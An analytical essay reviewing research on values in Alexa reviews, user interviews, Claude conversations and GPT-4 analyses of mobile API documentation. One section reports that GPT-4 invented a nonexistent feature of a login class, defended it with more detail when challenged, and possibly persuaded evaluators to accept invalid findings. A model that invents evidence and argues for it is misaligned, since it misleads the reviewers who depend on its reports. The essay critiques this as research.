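The analyst put these complaints into four categories, two of which, self-direction and conformity, are on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle. Each choice follows the review's wording. "A mind of its own" suggests that Alexa is overriding the user's choice, while the comparison with a dog suggests that it is not very intelligent. But the analyst gave nearly identical reasons for obedience and authority: Alexa is disobedient because it "doesn't listen to its users", and users have no authority over it because it doesn't listen to them.

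This affects the main result of the Alexa study, because freedom and obedience are two of the 23 values that the app supposedly ignores, and here both labels describe complaints that Alexa failed to hear or understand the user. If the analyst labelled the other reviews in the same way, one fault in speech recognition could account for several ignored values. The number of ignored values would then reflect how many ways users phrased the same complaint.

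The four reviews also have a large effect on the agreement figures. GPT-4 labelled all four as power and GPT-3.5 labelled them all as conformity, which accounts for half of the eight disagreements between the models. If the analyst had labelled all four as power, the match with GPT-4 would have risen from five reviews to eight. Labelling them all as conformity would have raised the match with GPT-3.5 from six to nine.

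People who value conformity subordinate their own wishes to those of parents, teachers or bosses. Schwartz's survey explains "obedient" as "dutiful, meeting obligations", according to dooy.info, a website that reproduces its wording, so a person who rates this item high wants to be dutiful herself. A user who shouts at Alexa wants it to do as she says, which doesn't show that she values obedience in herself. GPT-3.5 was presumably misled by the same words, since its label, "restraint", describes what the user seems to want from Alexa.

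Power fits better because it includes control over resources, and a smart speaker is a kind of resource. But nearly everyone wants to control the tools they use. Even the women farmers in Bangladesh, who put power last by a wide margin, presumably want their phones to respond. The review about "a mind of its own" comes closest of the four to expressing a real value, self-direction, because the reviewer seems to object to Alexa deciding for him. The other three are mostly about a quality that any voice assistant should have.

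The label "obedience" could be defended on the grounds that people also use their values to judge others, and many users treat Alexa as a person. *End-Users Know Best* (Aldeen, Young and colleagues, 2024) mentions an earlier analysis of 55,502 Alexa reviews in which a significant number of reviewers described it as an assistant, a friend or a family member. The interviewees in Wadham College's *"It's not her fault!" Trusting Alexa, Not Amazon* all attributed human traits to it to some extent. A parent who expects everyone in the house to do as they're told may be annoyed with Alexa for the same reason as with her children. The reviewer who wrote about politeness makes this kind of judgement, calling the new programmers "selfish and disrespectful" for removing Alexa's thank-yous. But we can't tell from "Alexa doesn't listen to me" whether the reviewer is offended or just wants the lights on.

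A developer can't work out what to build from it either. Alexa may have failed to notice that someone was speaking to it, misheard the words, or heard them correctly and done the wrong thing, and each fault needs a different repair. Requiring Alexa to repeat what it heard when it can't carry out a command would help in all these cases. The team could write this requirement without deciding between obedience and control.

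### Whose value is it?

Several other disagreements are about whether the label describes the reviewer or Alexa. One reviewer said they would enjoy the app more if it did its job, and did it at the right time. The analyst labelled this benevolence and loyalty, reasoning that Alexa is not loyal if it doesn't do its job. GPT-3.5 labelled it achievement and competence, and GPT-4 labelled it achievement and capability. Two of the paper's three authors reviewed the labels and found the models' labels more logical and reasonable. The paper doesn't say whether they knew which labels came from the models.

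The reviewer does want an app that works, and "competence" describes this more naturally than "loyalty". But achievement means a person's own success, and the reviewer says nothing about wanting to succeed. Like the analyst's, the models' labels therefore name a virtue that Alexa lacks rather than a value that the user holds. "Competence" also gives the developer nothing to work on, because the reviewer never says what the app failed to do.

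The difference between reviewer and product is clearest in a review about a boy with Down's syndrome. He tried to set up Voice ID, which lets Alexa recognise who is speaking, but Alexa didn't register his voice. He was very upset, and so was his older sibling, who wrote the review. The analyst labelled the review universalism and equality, because Alexa had failed to treat the boy equally. GPT-3.5 chose benevolence and "helping others", and GPT-4 chose benevolence and "care".

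The models' label, "care", probably fits Schwartz's theory better, because the reviewer is plainly worried about a brother. But the analyst's label, "equality", is more useful to a developer, because it points to a group of people whom the product serves worse than others, while "care" describes only the reviewer's kindness. "Equality" also suggests a requirement that people whose speech is unclear must be able to set up a voice profile or identify themselves in another way. The team can test this with recordings of speakers who have Down's syndrome.

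This case also goes against one of Bano and colleagues' general conclusions, that human analysts tend to focus on the emotional and personal side of a review, while language models focus on functions and skills. That describes some of the 18 reviews. For example, when a user said Alexa was fantastic at answering difficult questions, the analyst chose curiosity and GPT-3.5 chose competence. With the boy's voice profile, though, the models' labels concern the reviewer's feelings, and the analyst's label concerns what Alexa did.

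One reviewer complains that Alexa shares what people say, and their notifications, between the accounts of a household. The analyst and both models labelled this "privacy". They count as disagreeing only because the analyst placed privacy under self-direction, as a reader of Schwartz's map would, and the models placed it under security, as software engineers usually do. Neither choice is a mistake, because Schwartz gives privacy no fixed category. Bano and colleagues add that the analyst, unlike the models, mentions the lack of consent, and consent has more to do with making one's own decisions than with security.

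Under either heading, Alexa must play a person's messages and notifications only on the devices that this person has chosen. A team can easily test this by setting up two accounts in one home, sending a message to the first, and checking that the second doesn't receive it. Reading the review closely still helps, because a team told only that users want more security might add encryption, which wouldn't help someone whose flatmate hears her messages.

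The choice of category does affect the result when researchers add up their labels, so they would do better to report privacy separately.

The self-discipline result also depends on the analyst's choice of label. The review with this label comes from someone who uses Alexa "to be productive" and adds a lot of tasks and reminders. Self-discipline is an item under conformity, but a to-do list is more about getting things done than about restraint. Both models chose achievement, which fits at least as well. If other reviews labelled self-discipline are similar, a different analyst might not have found that Alexa addresses self-discipline at all.

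The models were not always better. One reviewer had heard that the app would let her connect more than one phone, and wrote that this was "NOT true". The analyst chose honesty, GPT-3.5 chose security and safety, and GPT-4 chose achievement and capability. The analyst saw that the reviewer was angry about being told something false. Going by GPT-4's label, Amazon should support more phones, but it could also meet the complaint by correcting its instructions. The complaint belongs under two of the ten kinds of dishonesty that Obie and colleagues found in app reviews, either false advertisements or inaccurate information, depending on who told her.

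Sometimes all three labels are poor. In one review, Alexa woke the user at three or four in the morning with announcements about a connection. The analyst chose universalism and peace, remarking that Alexa had destroyed a peaceful sleep, but Schwartz's item refers to "a world at peace". Both models chose security and safety, although the user was in no danger. A developer can see without these labels that Alexa should stay quiet at night unless the user has asked for an alarm.

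### Reviews sorted by fault

Other researchers have studied many more Alexa reviews without using a theory of values. They looked at reviews of skills, which are voice apps, mostly from outside companies, that do things like play quizzes, read the news or switch on lamps. For *Examining User Reviews of Conversational Systems* (2020), Atefi, Truelove and colleagues collected 100,252 reviews of 2,817 skills, and 23,134 of those reviews had one or two stars. Four of the researchers each read the same 100 low-rated reviews and labelled the main complaint in each one. Whenever no existing label fitted, they made a new one and started again from the first review. They then compared their labels, agreed on 16 types of problem and applied them to 1,000 more reviews.

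The most common complaint, with 213 reviews, was content that users found dull or didn't want, such as dark jokes. Trouble with connected devices, such as lamps and cameras, came second with 189. The next most common were trouble linking online services (83), plain errors (81) and skills that had become worse, often after an update (75). Nine of the 16 types of complaint had not appeared in an earlier study of phone apps. These nine include robotic voices, commands that are too long to remember and conversations that the user can't end.

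Atefi and colleagues also split the complaint that Alexa doesn't understand into problems with intents and problems with entities, a distinction developers use when they build a skill. An "intent" is what the user wants Alexa to do, and an "entity" is a detail it needs in order to do it. If someone asks for "Easy on me" by Adele, playing music is the intent, and the song and the singer are entities. One of the 18 reviews in the relabelling study is about this request. Alexa kept playing other Adele songs at random, so it had apparently recognized the intent and the singer but not the title.

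Under Atefi and colleagues' scheme, this would be a misunderstood entity, and the developer would start by checking how Alexa recognises song titles. The song may also have been missing from the user's music service. The analyst chose the value labels self-direction and choosing one's own goals, GPT-3.5 chose stimulation and novelty, and GPT-4 chose hedonism and pleasure. Pleasure is a reasonable guess at why someone would listen to Adele, but none of these labels helps anyone find the fault.

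However, sorting complaints by type of fault can hide how serious a fault is for a particular user. A reviewer with multiple sclerosis had hoped to call for help by telling Alexa about a fall, but found that each skill needs its own trigger words, which are hard to remember in an emergency. Atefi and colleagues discuss this review together with complaints about wordy commands. The fault may well be the same, but it is a nuisance for most users and could leave this one lying on the floor for hours. An analyst who asked about values would probably have noted security or independence, which could help a team decide which commands to simplify first.

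Aldeen and colleagues gathered even more reviews, 715,885 from Amazon's American skills store, posted between January 2016 and March 2023. They kept the 238,238 most clearly negative ones and looked for five frustrations, such as skills that stop working or keep talking, and five kinds of violation of Amazon's rules for skills, such as advertising or collecting personal data. They left out suggestions and general dissatisfaction, which they considered too subjective.

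Three annotators practised on 200 reviews each, discussed their differences, and repeated this with 600 and then 1,200. Their average kappa was 0.81, far above the 0.25 and 0.21 between the human and the models in the relabelling study. Part of the difference must come from the training and discussions. It is also easier to agree that a skill has stopped working than on which value that failure violates.

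The team then trained a classifier, which found 131,855 reviews reporting frustrations and 17,820 reporting violations of the rules. It had an F1 score of 0.91 in tests on labelled reviews. The researchers later checked 600 of its labels by hand and judged 552 correct, although they describe drawing only 400 reviews for this check. Of the frustrated reviewers, 46% wrote that a skill could not connect to a device or an account, and 12% wrote that it did not understand them.

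Only 2,383 reviews were about data collection, which is 0.3% of all the reviews and 1% of the negative ones. As with the menstruation apps, users can't complain about data collection they haven't noticed. Aldeen and colleagues cite another study in which privacy and security together made up about 2% of smart speaker reviews. Two of the 18 reviews in the sample are about privacy, which is another sign that the sample doesn't reflect how often people raise a subject.

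Amazon's rules are more practical than value categories because they are already close to requirements. A skill for children must not collect personal information, and no skill may ask for a five-star rating. One reviewer complained that a music skill's constant requests for ratings had woken a baby. The Alexa analyst might have labelled this complaint "peace". Under Amazon's rules, the requests are a prohibited promotion, and anyone can check for them by using the skill.

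Aldeen and colleagues tested Alexa skills directly by connecting GPT-3.5 to Amazon's developer simulator, where the model could hold a typed conversation with a skill and answer its questions for up to 15 turns. They tested the skills with the most complaints, along with skills for children and for health, and found 228 that broke at least one rule. Neither the Alexa study nor the relabelling study includes such a test, so they can't show whether a complaint reflects a broken product or a user's mistake.

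Of 121 children's skills whose reviews had reported violations, 38 did break a rule. Fifteen of these collected personal data, including one for potty training that began by asking for the child's name. Another ten sent children to other skills or outside Alexa, and seven promoted something, for example by asking for five stars. The researchers found no reviews complaining about these last 17.

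## Assistants studied through interviews, questionnaires and conversation logs

Many labels in the study of Alexa reviews described something the app lacked, such as intelligence, rather than something the reviewer cared about in life, and nobody could ask the reviewers what they had meant. Researchers in Austria talked to 30 Alexa users for *Emotional responses to human values in technology* (2022). Their method, which they call the Emotion Value Assessment, records which emotion went with which value and whether the value belonged to the device or to the person.

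### Anger at the device, fear for oneself

In autumn 2018, the team interviewed five of the users by phone for about an hour each, and used what they learned to plan six focus groups with the other 25. In the groups, participants completed sentences such as "I will never forget how Alexa …" and discussed the answers. Most participants were young men. The median age was 23, and 63% of participants were students.

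Three coders then labelled the transcripts. They started from a long list of values collected from engineering, law, philosophy and psychology, and revised it as they read. They labelled emotions with six basic types: love, joy, surprise, sadness, fear and anger. For each value, they recorded whether Alexa served or harmed it, and whether it was "artifact-based" or "person-based". For example, if a visually impaired person can control Alexa by voice, accessibility is a value of the device and independence is a value of the person. Similarly, data protection is a value of the device and privacy is a value of the person.

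The researchers counted how often each value occurred in the same passage as each emotion, and weighted the counts by how strongly people expressed themselves:

score = sum of (emotion weight × value weight) over all occurrences

A weight is 2 for strong wording ("totally"), 0.5 for weak wording ("a little") and 1 otherwise. Participants expressed anger about Alexa's lack of transparency 15 times. In four cases the coders marked either the emotion or the value as strong, in one they marked the emotion as weak, and in the other ten they marked neither. The score is therefore 4 × 2 + 1 × 0.5 + 10 × 1 = 18.5.

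| Emotion | Total score | Where it mostly occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 294 | Faults of the device: functionality (70), usability (43), reliability (31), simplicity (26), transparency (19) |
| Joy | 184 | Benefits to the person: comfort (17.5), quality of life (15), humour (15), playfulness (14) |
| Surprise | 155 | Faults of the device and benefits to the person |
| Sadness (all of it disappointment) | 125 | Faults of the device |
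| Fear | 107 | Harm to the person: privacy (10.5), autonomy (9). Faults of the device: transparency (8), reliability (7) |

Love appeared only as affection, and only in response to Alexa's human-likeness.

Almost all the anger (284 of 294) was about faults of the device, mostly simple malfunctions. Fear was split about evenly between the device and the person. Participants worried that Alexa was always listening, often because it had switched on without being called. One man feared for his autonomy. He used to take pride in finding unusual films by reading reviews, but had come to watch whatever Alexa suggested, and he called it "a dictator". His concern is close to what Schwartz means by self-direction, and counting malfunctions would not have revealed it.

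The scores are less precise than they look. The 235 passages produced 768 pairs of a value and an emotion, so the average passage counts more than three times. For example, one complaint about getting trapped in an Alexa skill counts as disappointment over functionality, usability, speed and simplicity. Strong wording also doubles a score, so the 10.5 for fear about privacy could come from a handful of remarks. The method drops every passage without an emotion, so it misses values that people discuss calmly. The labels are fairly consistent, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85, which corrects for chance as kappa does. By contrast, a single analyst had labelled the Alexa reviews.

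The pairing of device and person is the most useful part for developers. They can't work out what to change from a user's fear for their privacy alone, but the passages behind it point to the unprompted activations. A team could limit how often Alexa may switch on without its wake word, and test this by playing it several hours of television. For ordinary malfunctions, which account for most of the anger, the researchers recommend simpler usability tests, because knowing the value or the emotion wouldn't help anyone fix them.

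### A values questionnaire for users of Siri and Alexa

The Austrian team doubted that asking people about their general values beforehand could predict their reactions to a device, because users may not foresee which values it will affect. Golden (2018) had tried something similar that spring in *Differences in the Use of AI Assistants*, a University of Texas master's report on whether people's values influence their use of Siri, Alexa, Google Assistant and Microsoft's Cortana.

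Golden recruited 39 people through social media and a university mailing list. Of these, 28 were women and 31 had used an assistant, though none had used Cortana. They answered a gender-neutral version of the PVQ with 21 portraits, on a scale from −2 (very much like me) to 2 (not like me at all). They rated the portraits about equality (−1.49), listening to people who are different (−1.35) and caring for nature (−1.32) as most like themselves. All three belong to universalism, which ranks high in most countries. They rated the portrait about following religious or family customs as least like themselves (0.35).

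Golden reports raw averages and concludes from a score of −0.89 on one portrait that the participants valued their personal security. But the average over all 21 portraits is −0.64, so the participants found most of them somewhat like themselves. The second security portrait, about a strong state that protects its citizens, scored 0.08, so the two average −0.41. Centring this on the overall average and reversing the sign, so that higher means more important, gives security a priority of −0.23, slightly below average.

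The report says some values correlate with assistant use but gives no figure for the correlation and no separate averages for users and non-users. With eight non-users, a standard test would reliably detect only differences larger than one standard deviation, which is very large for a value. The questionnaire has no portrait about privacy, although the report treats privacy as a main reason for using or avoiding assistants.

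The interviews with ten of the users are more informative. All ten had experienced problems with their assistants, usually with voice recognition, and half were dissatisfied overall. One user who had moved from Australia to Sweden couldn't use the recipe feature or connect a robot vacuum cleaner, because Google Assistant still behaved as if it were in Australia. Another had to change the whole phone's language to speak to the assistant in a different language.

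Golden found three themes: whether the assistant works, whether people trust its manufacturer, and how they weigh privacy against convenience. The first two partly reflect the interview script, which included questions about a frustrating experience and whether the manufacturer mattered. One participant trusted Google with personal data but would have expected Facebook to sell it. This shows a limit of requirements for a single product, since no feature of a Facebook assistant would easily change that expectation. All ten participants felt some discomfort about data collection, but one who had disliked the idea of "a robot listening in" then "just got used to it".

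Golden acknowledges that the participants selected themselves and that the sample was small. Seven of the ten interviewees were between 22 and 25, and eight worked or studied in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. The report is a reasonable first look for a student project, but it doesn't establish that values influence whether people use assistants.

### The values Claude expresses

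Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, has data on far more conversations than any interviewer could collect. For *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) started with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025, kept the 308,210 in which Claude had to make subjective judgements, and had a Claude model label the values in each one.

The study mainly measures the values the assistant expresses rather than those its users hold. Huang and colleagues define an AI value as any normative consideration that appears to influence a response. If someone complains about their job and Claude suggests reshaping their role, the label might be "personal agency", though the user may care much more about a quiet life. The researchers make no claim about the model's inner workings.

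They gave the labelling model no list to choose from, and it produced 3,307 different AI values. The most common were helpfulness (in 23.4% of the conversations), professionalism (22.9%), transparency (17.4%), clarity (16.6%) and thoroughness (14.3%). The team then used software to group the values by meaning and edited the results by hand. Practical values made up 31.4% of all occurrences, epistemic values (those about knowledge and reasoning) 22.2%, social values 21.4%, protective values 13.9% and personal values 11.1%.

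The researchers also collected 2,483 values from users. To protect privacy, they counted only values that users stated explicitly, whereas Claude's could be implied. This helps explain why they found no user values in 54.9% of the conversations, compared with 1.4% for Claude. The most common user value, authenticity, appeared in only 3.8% of conversations, most often when people wanted help with marketing, fiction or job applications. Many of these users may have been trying to make a text sound authentic rather than to live authentically.

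A similar confusion arises with Claude's values. When Claude writes a prayer, the label may be "religious devotion", though Claude is only doing what the user asked. The researchers call it arguable whether such a value should be extracted, or attributed to Claude at all. Six reviewers checked labels from 80 conversations and found the AI values acceptable in 98.8% of them. But the labels only had to cover the values a reviewer would have thought of, not match them exactly, and the researchers did not measure how well the reviewers agreed with one another.

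The team found possible jailbreaks (attempts to get around Claude's safeguards) through rare value labels such as "dominance" and "amorality", and passed them on to Anthropic's safety staff.

### Adding usability and human-likeness

Helpfulness falls under benevolence in Schwartz's theory, but clarity and thoroughness have no obvious place in it. Huang and colleagues suggest that AI systems may need their own framework. They doubt that a language model's score for "valuing hedonism" would be very informative about its behaviour. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) objects to Schwartz's questionnaire on similar grounds, because the questionnaire is meant for someone with coherent preferences about the world.

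Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, wanted to keep Schwartz's theory and extend it. They reviewed 411 papers on fitting AI to people and people to AI, and sorted the values they found into his ten categories. For the rest they added a group called "Desired Values for AI Tools", with two new categories:

| New category | Definition | Examples |
|---|---|---|
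| Usability | Competence as people experience it when using the AI | accessibility, convenience, adaptability, economy |
| Human-likeness | Resemblance to human intelligence and behaviour | explainability, autonomy, awareness |

The first category would have helped with the Alexa reviews, because an analyst could have filed "Alexa doesn't listen to me" under usability instead of choosing between obedience and authority. But the extension doesn't consistently separate people's values from product qualities. Shen and colleagues still list accuracy and efficiency under achievement, although an assistant's accuracy isn't evidence that its user is ambitious. Explainability is also an odd example of human-likeness, since people often explain their own decisions poorly.

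Schwartz tested his categories by checking whether the same people rate related values highly. The two new categories come from sorting research papers, so nobody knows whether survey responses would support them or which of the other ten they would conflict with. People may not agree that human-likeness is desirable. One Austrian participant imagined Alexa as a nice, dark-haired, middle-aged woman, while one of Golden's interviewees saw no need "for a machine to become a human".

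### A fixed list or one built from data

A fixed list of values lets researchers compare groups from different studies. Conformity was below average in Golden's sample, with a centred priority of −0.45, but above average among the women farmers in Bangladesh, where it ranked first at +0.57. The size of the gap means little because the two questionnaires differ in length and scale. *Value-Rich, Differently Organized* (2026) likewise uses Schwartz's ten values to compare debates between people with debates generated by AI. Researchers can also check other measurements against a fixed questionnaire. *AI and My Values* (2026), which studies how well a chatbot can infer its users' values from casual conversation, uses Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire partly because stable values make a reliable benchmark.

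Lists built from data are harder to compare. Transparency appears in both the Austrian and the Claude results, but the Austrians were mostly talking about what happens to their data. Anthropic's own open list was too long for comparing models, so the company had to turn it into a fixed one first. *Claude's values across models and languages*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, merged the 3,307 values into 339 and used a Claude model to mark each one as present or absent in 309,815 new conversations. It then reduced the 339 to four scales, such as warmth versus rigour. Claude leaned most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic, and most towards rigour in English and Russian. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* points out that the four scales account for only about 15% of the variation that remains after controlling for task, topic and the user's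 values.

The open list seems to cover more values. Huang and colleagues think that every value in Schwartz's theory has an equivalent somewhere in theirs, while few lists of human values include anything like logical coherence. The Austrian team also advises others to draw values from what users say, because no predefined list fits every situation. But an open list has a lot of overlap and clutter. "Clarity" and "clear communication" are separate entries among the ten most common user values, and three quarters of Claude's values each occur in fewer than about 120 conversations. An open list also can't show which values are missing, because it contains only those that came up. Shen and colleagues started from Schwartz's theory, so they could see that none of their 411 papers examined loyalty, obedience or protecting the environment.

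With either kind of list, the values found still depend on the instructions. Huang and colleagues show this with a public chat log in which a user asks for shorter product titles for an online shop. Their main prompt, which counts implied values as well as stated ones, produced four values for the assistant: helpfulness, efficiency, clarity and practical competence. A stricter prompt, which asked for explicitly stated values and excluded ordinary politeness and professionalism, produced "none" for the same conversation. The difference comes entirely from what the researchers decided to count. A fixed list would limit the possible answers, but someone would still have to decide whether shortening a title expresses a value at all.

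The choice of conversations matters just as much. Anthropic's filter kept 44% of conversations as subjective, including technical questions about how to design a database. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) looks for conflicts between Schwartz's values in users' requests. It considered only requests for advice and found 92 among 10,000, or 0.9%. The two studies used different conversations and had different research questions, but anyone who quotes a figure for how often values come up in chats also needs to describe the filter.

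Circumstances can also affect questionnaire answers. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that talking to a language model temporarily shifts people's value priorities towards a personal focus, so researchers who want to know a user's usual priorities should give the questionnaire before the conversation.

The better choice for a team working on an assistant depends on its question. To compare users' priorities in two countries, the team needs to use the same questionnaire in both. To find out how the assistant affects its users, the team can start with users' own accounts and add labels as it reads them, but it should fix the labels and the coding instructions before counting anything. Otherwise, a rise in complaints about autonomy after an update may only mean that the coders have started using that label more often.

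## Mobile programming interfaces: a language model looks for value risks

Reviews, interviews and conversation logs reveal value violations only after people have started using a product. Developers could look for risks earlier, in the documentation of application programming interfaces (APIs). An API is a ready-made set of commands that lets an app use someone else's software, for example to take a picture, read the step counter or accept a payment. Google and Apple supply the standard APIs for Android phones and iPhones, and other developers have published thousands more. API documentation describes what the commands do and which data they handle.

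If a developer reads in an advertising API's documentation that it records the phone's location every hour, they can foresee a privacy problem before building the app. The same API can cause this problem in thousands of apps, whether or not their users notice it. But documentation only describes what an API makes possible, so a camera API's documentation is the same whether an app uses it to scan receipts or to secretly photograph its user.

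### Ten rules written by hand

The earlier paper *A First Step Towards Detecting Values-violating Defects in Android APIs* (Li, Obie and Khalajzadeh, 2021) used ten rules for six Android APIs to search the code of finished apps for risky API uses. One rule reports a violation of hedonism if an animation repeats forever or lasts longer than two seconds. Another flags background music without a stop or pause control, which may go against users' pleasure and independence. A developer can turn that rule directly into a requirement that users can stop the music.

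Other rules have little to do with the value they are supposed to protect. The researchers argue that advertisements go against universalism if they don't represent users' different backgrounds. To detect this, their program checks whether an app imports ExoPlayer, Google's software for playing audio and video. It doesn't analyze the advertisements themselves, so an app that shows cookery videos could fail the test.

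Li and colleagues tested the rules on 46 apps that they had labelled by hand, and reported an average recall of 0.84. This average includes a recall of 1.0 for three APIs for which the 46 apps contained no violations. Without these three, the average is 0.78. In a larger run on 10,000 apps, the rules flagged 31% of music apps and 28% of news apps, compared with 8% of finance apps. The rules may mostly have found apps that play audio and video.

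### Which values does an interface support?

Somebody has to write such rules for each API, whereas a language model can read any documentation. In *Venturing ChatGPT's lens to explore human values in software artifacts*, Mougouei, Rafi and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-3.5 the documentation of 3,000 Android and iOS APIs. They asked it to name up to three of Schwartz's value items that each API supports for the app's users, and to give a reason for each item.

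The model produced about 9,000 labels. Benevolence was the most common category, with 22%. The model also labelled 46% of the APIs as supporting universalism, mostly by protecting the environment, which is hard to believe. In a pilot, it labelled a library for zoom animations as supporting users' freedom because they could customise the animation, although developers do that. Six experts, all co-authors, checked a tenth of the labels and endorsed 75% of those.

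The pilot also shows that the task is hard for people. Two software experts studied Schwartz's theory, practised on a few examples and labelled 50 APIs separately. Their agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.33. When the researchers asked for reasons, the experts often said things like "It might… but I am not sure". GPT-3.5's labels depended on how the question was worded. When the prompt emphasised that an API had to be "directly aligned" with a value, the model labelled almost none as aligned.

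### From 1,200 interfaces to 229 concerns

Much of the same team then used a newer model, GPT-4, to look for potential harms in the documentation of 1,200 Android and iOS APIs (Mougouei, Pham and colleagues, 2026, *Toward explaining value concerns in software artifacts*). The researchers call these "value concerns", meaning conditions that could lead to a value violation. They wanted explanations they could check, because a label alone doesn't tell a developer what could go wrong.

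The prompt defined the app's user, listed Schwartz's categories and items, and included the documentation and some sample answers. GPT-4 had to name and explain up to three violations. Each explanation had to rely on explicit evidence in the documentation, describe a significant and likely harm, and be specific to the API.

Seven evaluators with software experience then read the documentation and GPT-4's reasons. Evaluators who agreed with a finding could accept it at once. Otherwise, they asked for clarification, and could then accept the finding, remain undecided or dispute it. If they disputed it, they gave their reason and GPT-4 replied. The exchange ended with the evaluator accepting the finding, GPT-4 withdrawing it, or the two still disagreeing.

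The evaluators endorsed 82% of the findings, remained undecided about 14% and still rejected 2% at the end. GPT-4 withdrew 1%. Two more rounds of checking followed.

| Stage | Who decided | Findings left |
|---|---|---|
| First reading | GPT-4 | about 440 |
| Dialogue | Seven evaluators | 364 |
| Reassessment, with definitions of the values and examples of valid concerns | The language model | 309 |
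| Final rating | Two raters for each finding, with a mediator | 229 |

The first number follows from the other figures, since 364 is 82% of about 440. Only about half of GPT-4's original findings therefore reached the final list, far fewer than the 82% endorsed after dialogue. Some of the excluded findings may also have been valid, because the raters never saw the 55 that the model dropped in the reassessment. The 229 concerns on the final list belong to 136 APIs, so nearly nine in ten of the APIs had none.

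To see what people would find without GPT-4's explanations, the researchers had two raters study 42 of the APIs independently. Checking every value for every API would have taken too long, so the raters received a list of the values GPT-4 had named for each API and could add others. They agreed on 21 concerns. GPT-4 found 11 of these (a recall of 52%) and raised about five false alarms (a precision of 68%).

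With so few cases, the true recall could be anywhere from about 32% to 72%. The list of values may also have inflated the measured recall. It drew the raters' attention to values GPT-4 had already identified, so they were more likely to overlook the ones it had missed. Mougouei and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

In another test on 33 APIs, the researchers added the 21 agreed concerns and Schwartz's definitions of the values to the prompt. Precision rose from 62% to 70%, and recall from 50% to 53%. They used this prompt for the reassessment.

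### The login exception

The paper includes some of the findings that evaluators still rejected after debating them. One concerns `LoginException`, a standard Java class that Android apps can use to signal an error (an "exception") during login. The documentation describes it as "the basic login exception" and mentions no personal data, but GPT-4 labeled it a threat to the user's public image, which is part of the value of power.

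| GPT-4's reasoning | Support in the documentation |
|---|---|
| The API has a feature called "manage user data" | None |
| The feature lets an app access or share personal data | None |
| Mishandling could disclose the data to third parties | None |
| The disclosure could damage the user's public image | None, though it would be possible if the earlier steps were true |

Each step sounds reasonable if one accepts the step before it. Leaked data can embarrass people, and an evaluator thinking about that may forget to check whether the feature exists. When asked to clarify, GPT-4 repeated the invented feature and added more detail about the harm. The quickest way to test such a chain of reasoning is to check its first step against the documentation.

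A developer could automate part of this test by requiring the model to quote the sentence behind each finding and having a program check that the sentence exists. This would have stopped the login finding, but not every bad one. For a library that sends web requests, GPT-4 correctly noted that the documentation does not mention the environment, but it classified this omission as a violation of "protecting the environment", a standard by which nearly every API would violate nearly every value.

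A sound explanation, by contrast, leads quickly to a requirement. One API on the final list gives feedback through colours, which puts colour-blind users at a disadvantage. This reasoning is easy to check, and the developer can require each colour-coded message to include a symbol or a word as well. Testers can confirm this by switching the screen to greyscale. Another API recognises dates in ordinary text and may work less well for people who don't write them in English. A team can test it with dates in its users' languages.

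### Persuasive explanations

Evaluators accepted 56% of the endorsed findings at once and the other 44% only after a clarification or debate. In the final rating, 78% of the findings accepted at once proved valid, compared with 68% of those accepted after either a clarification or a debate. Mougouei and colleagues conclude that continued discussion made evaluators more susceptible to the model's persuasion.

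That may be true, but there is a simpler explanation for at least part of the gap. Evaluators asked for clarification when they had doubts, and doubtful findings are more likely to be wrong, so we would expect a lower percentage even if the clarifications had persuaded nobody. The gap is also only just larger than chance would easily produce, assuming the 309 rated findings divide between the groups in about the same proportions. A better test would give the same doubtful findings to two groups of evaluators and show the clarifications to only one of them.

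Still, the dialogue didn't work well as a filter, since almost a third of the findings that people accepted after talking to GPT-4 were invalid. The wording of the prompts may have contributed. The clarification prompt told GPT-4 that the user was not convinced and asked it to clarify its justification. It did not ask whether the finding was correct, so it in effect instructed GPT-4 to defend the finding. In the 2025 study, the debate prompt at least asked the model whether it was willing to change its opinion.

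The final raters had to judge GPT-4's explanations, so they could be persuaded too. The four who had taken part in the dialogue did not rate findings they had endorsed, and two others were new to the task. However, all were co-authors. No practising developers or app users from outside the team judged whether the 229 concerns matter.

### When the raters agreed

The two studies by Mougouei and colleagues report very different kappas for different tasks.

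| Task | Kappa | Calculated |
|---|---|---|
| Find the values that 50 APIs support | 0.33 | before discussion |
| Find concerns in 42 APIs, with a list of likely values | 0.71 | before discussion |
| Decide whether given concerns about 33 APIs are valid | 0.80 | before discussion |
| Decide whether the 309 reassessed concerns are valid | 0.86 | after discussion |

The kappa of 0.86 measures agreement reached through discussion, as do the kappas that Perera and colleagues reported for research papers. Mougouei and colleagues had themselves warned in 2025 that such high kappas can hide how subjective the task is, and mentioned that study as an example.

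In the other three figures, agreement is low when people have to find values on their own and much higher when they judge a shortlist or a finished explanation. The tasks and raters also differ, so the help may not explain the whole increase. Still, if a team uses a language model to suggest concerns, its members will probably agree more than they would without it, even if the suggestions are wrong.

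### What the concerns are about

Self-direction accounts for 31% of the final list and security for 24%, followed by achievement (14%), power (12%) and stimulation (6%). The other five categories share the remaining 13%. Benevolence comes last with three concerns, or 1%, although it came first in the keyword search of app reviews and when the team asked GPT-3.5 which values APIs support. The two API studies used different models and samples of APIs, but the change in rank is probably due mostly to their different questions, because almost any API helps somebody and few stop their users from helping others.

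The order of the top two values depends on whether privacy counts as self-direction or security. Most of the self-direction concerns are about privacy, which the researchers' prompt listed under self-direction. When GPT-4 labelled Alexa reviews without a list, it put privacy under security. If privacy were counted that way here, security would lead by a wide margin.

Security also includes many concerns that are not about Schwartz's value of security. GPT-4 sometimes linked a software weakness to the user's health or family security. If the weakness was real, the raters kept the finding and relabelled it "software security". This helps developers, but it means that part of the 24% describes a quality of the product rather than a human value.

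The researchers also had the model sort the concerns by cause, and a person corrected 21% of its choices. They then grouped the causes into ten themes. The table shows the five largest themes, each with an invented requirement to show what a developer could do about it.

| Theme | Concerns | A possible requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting, sharing and reusing personal data | 82 | The app sends no personal data through the API until the user agrees |
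| Weak protection and unreliable operation | 30 | The app encrypts everything it sends through the API |
| Rigid APIs that limit users' choices | 25 | Users can pause and replay any video |
| Too little feedback or too few features | 24 | The app shows progress during any task longer than three seconds |
| Access to location, camera and biometric data | 17 | The app shows a symbol whenever it records the user's location |

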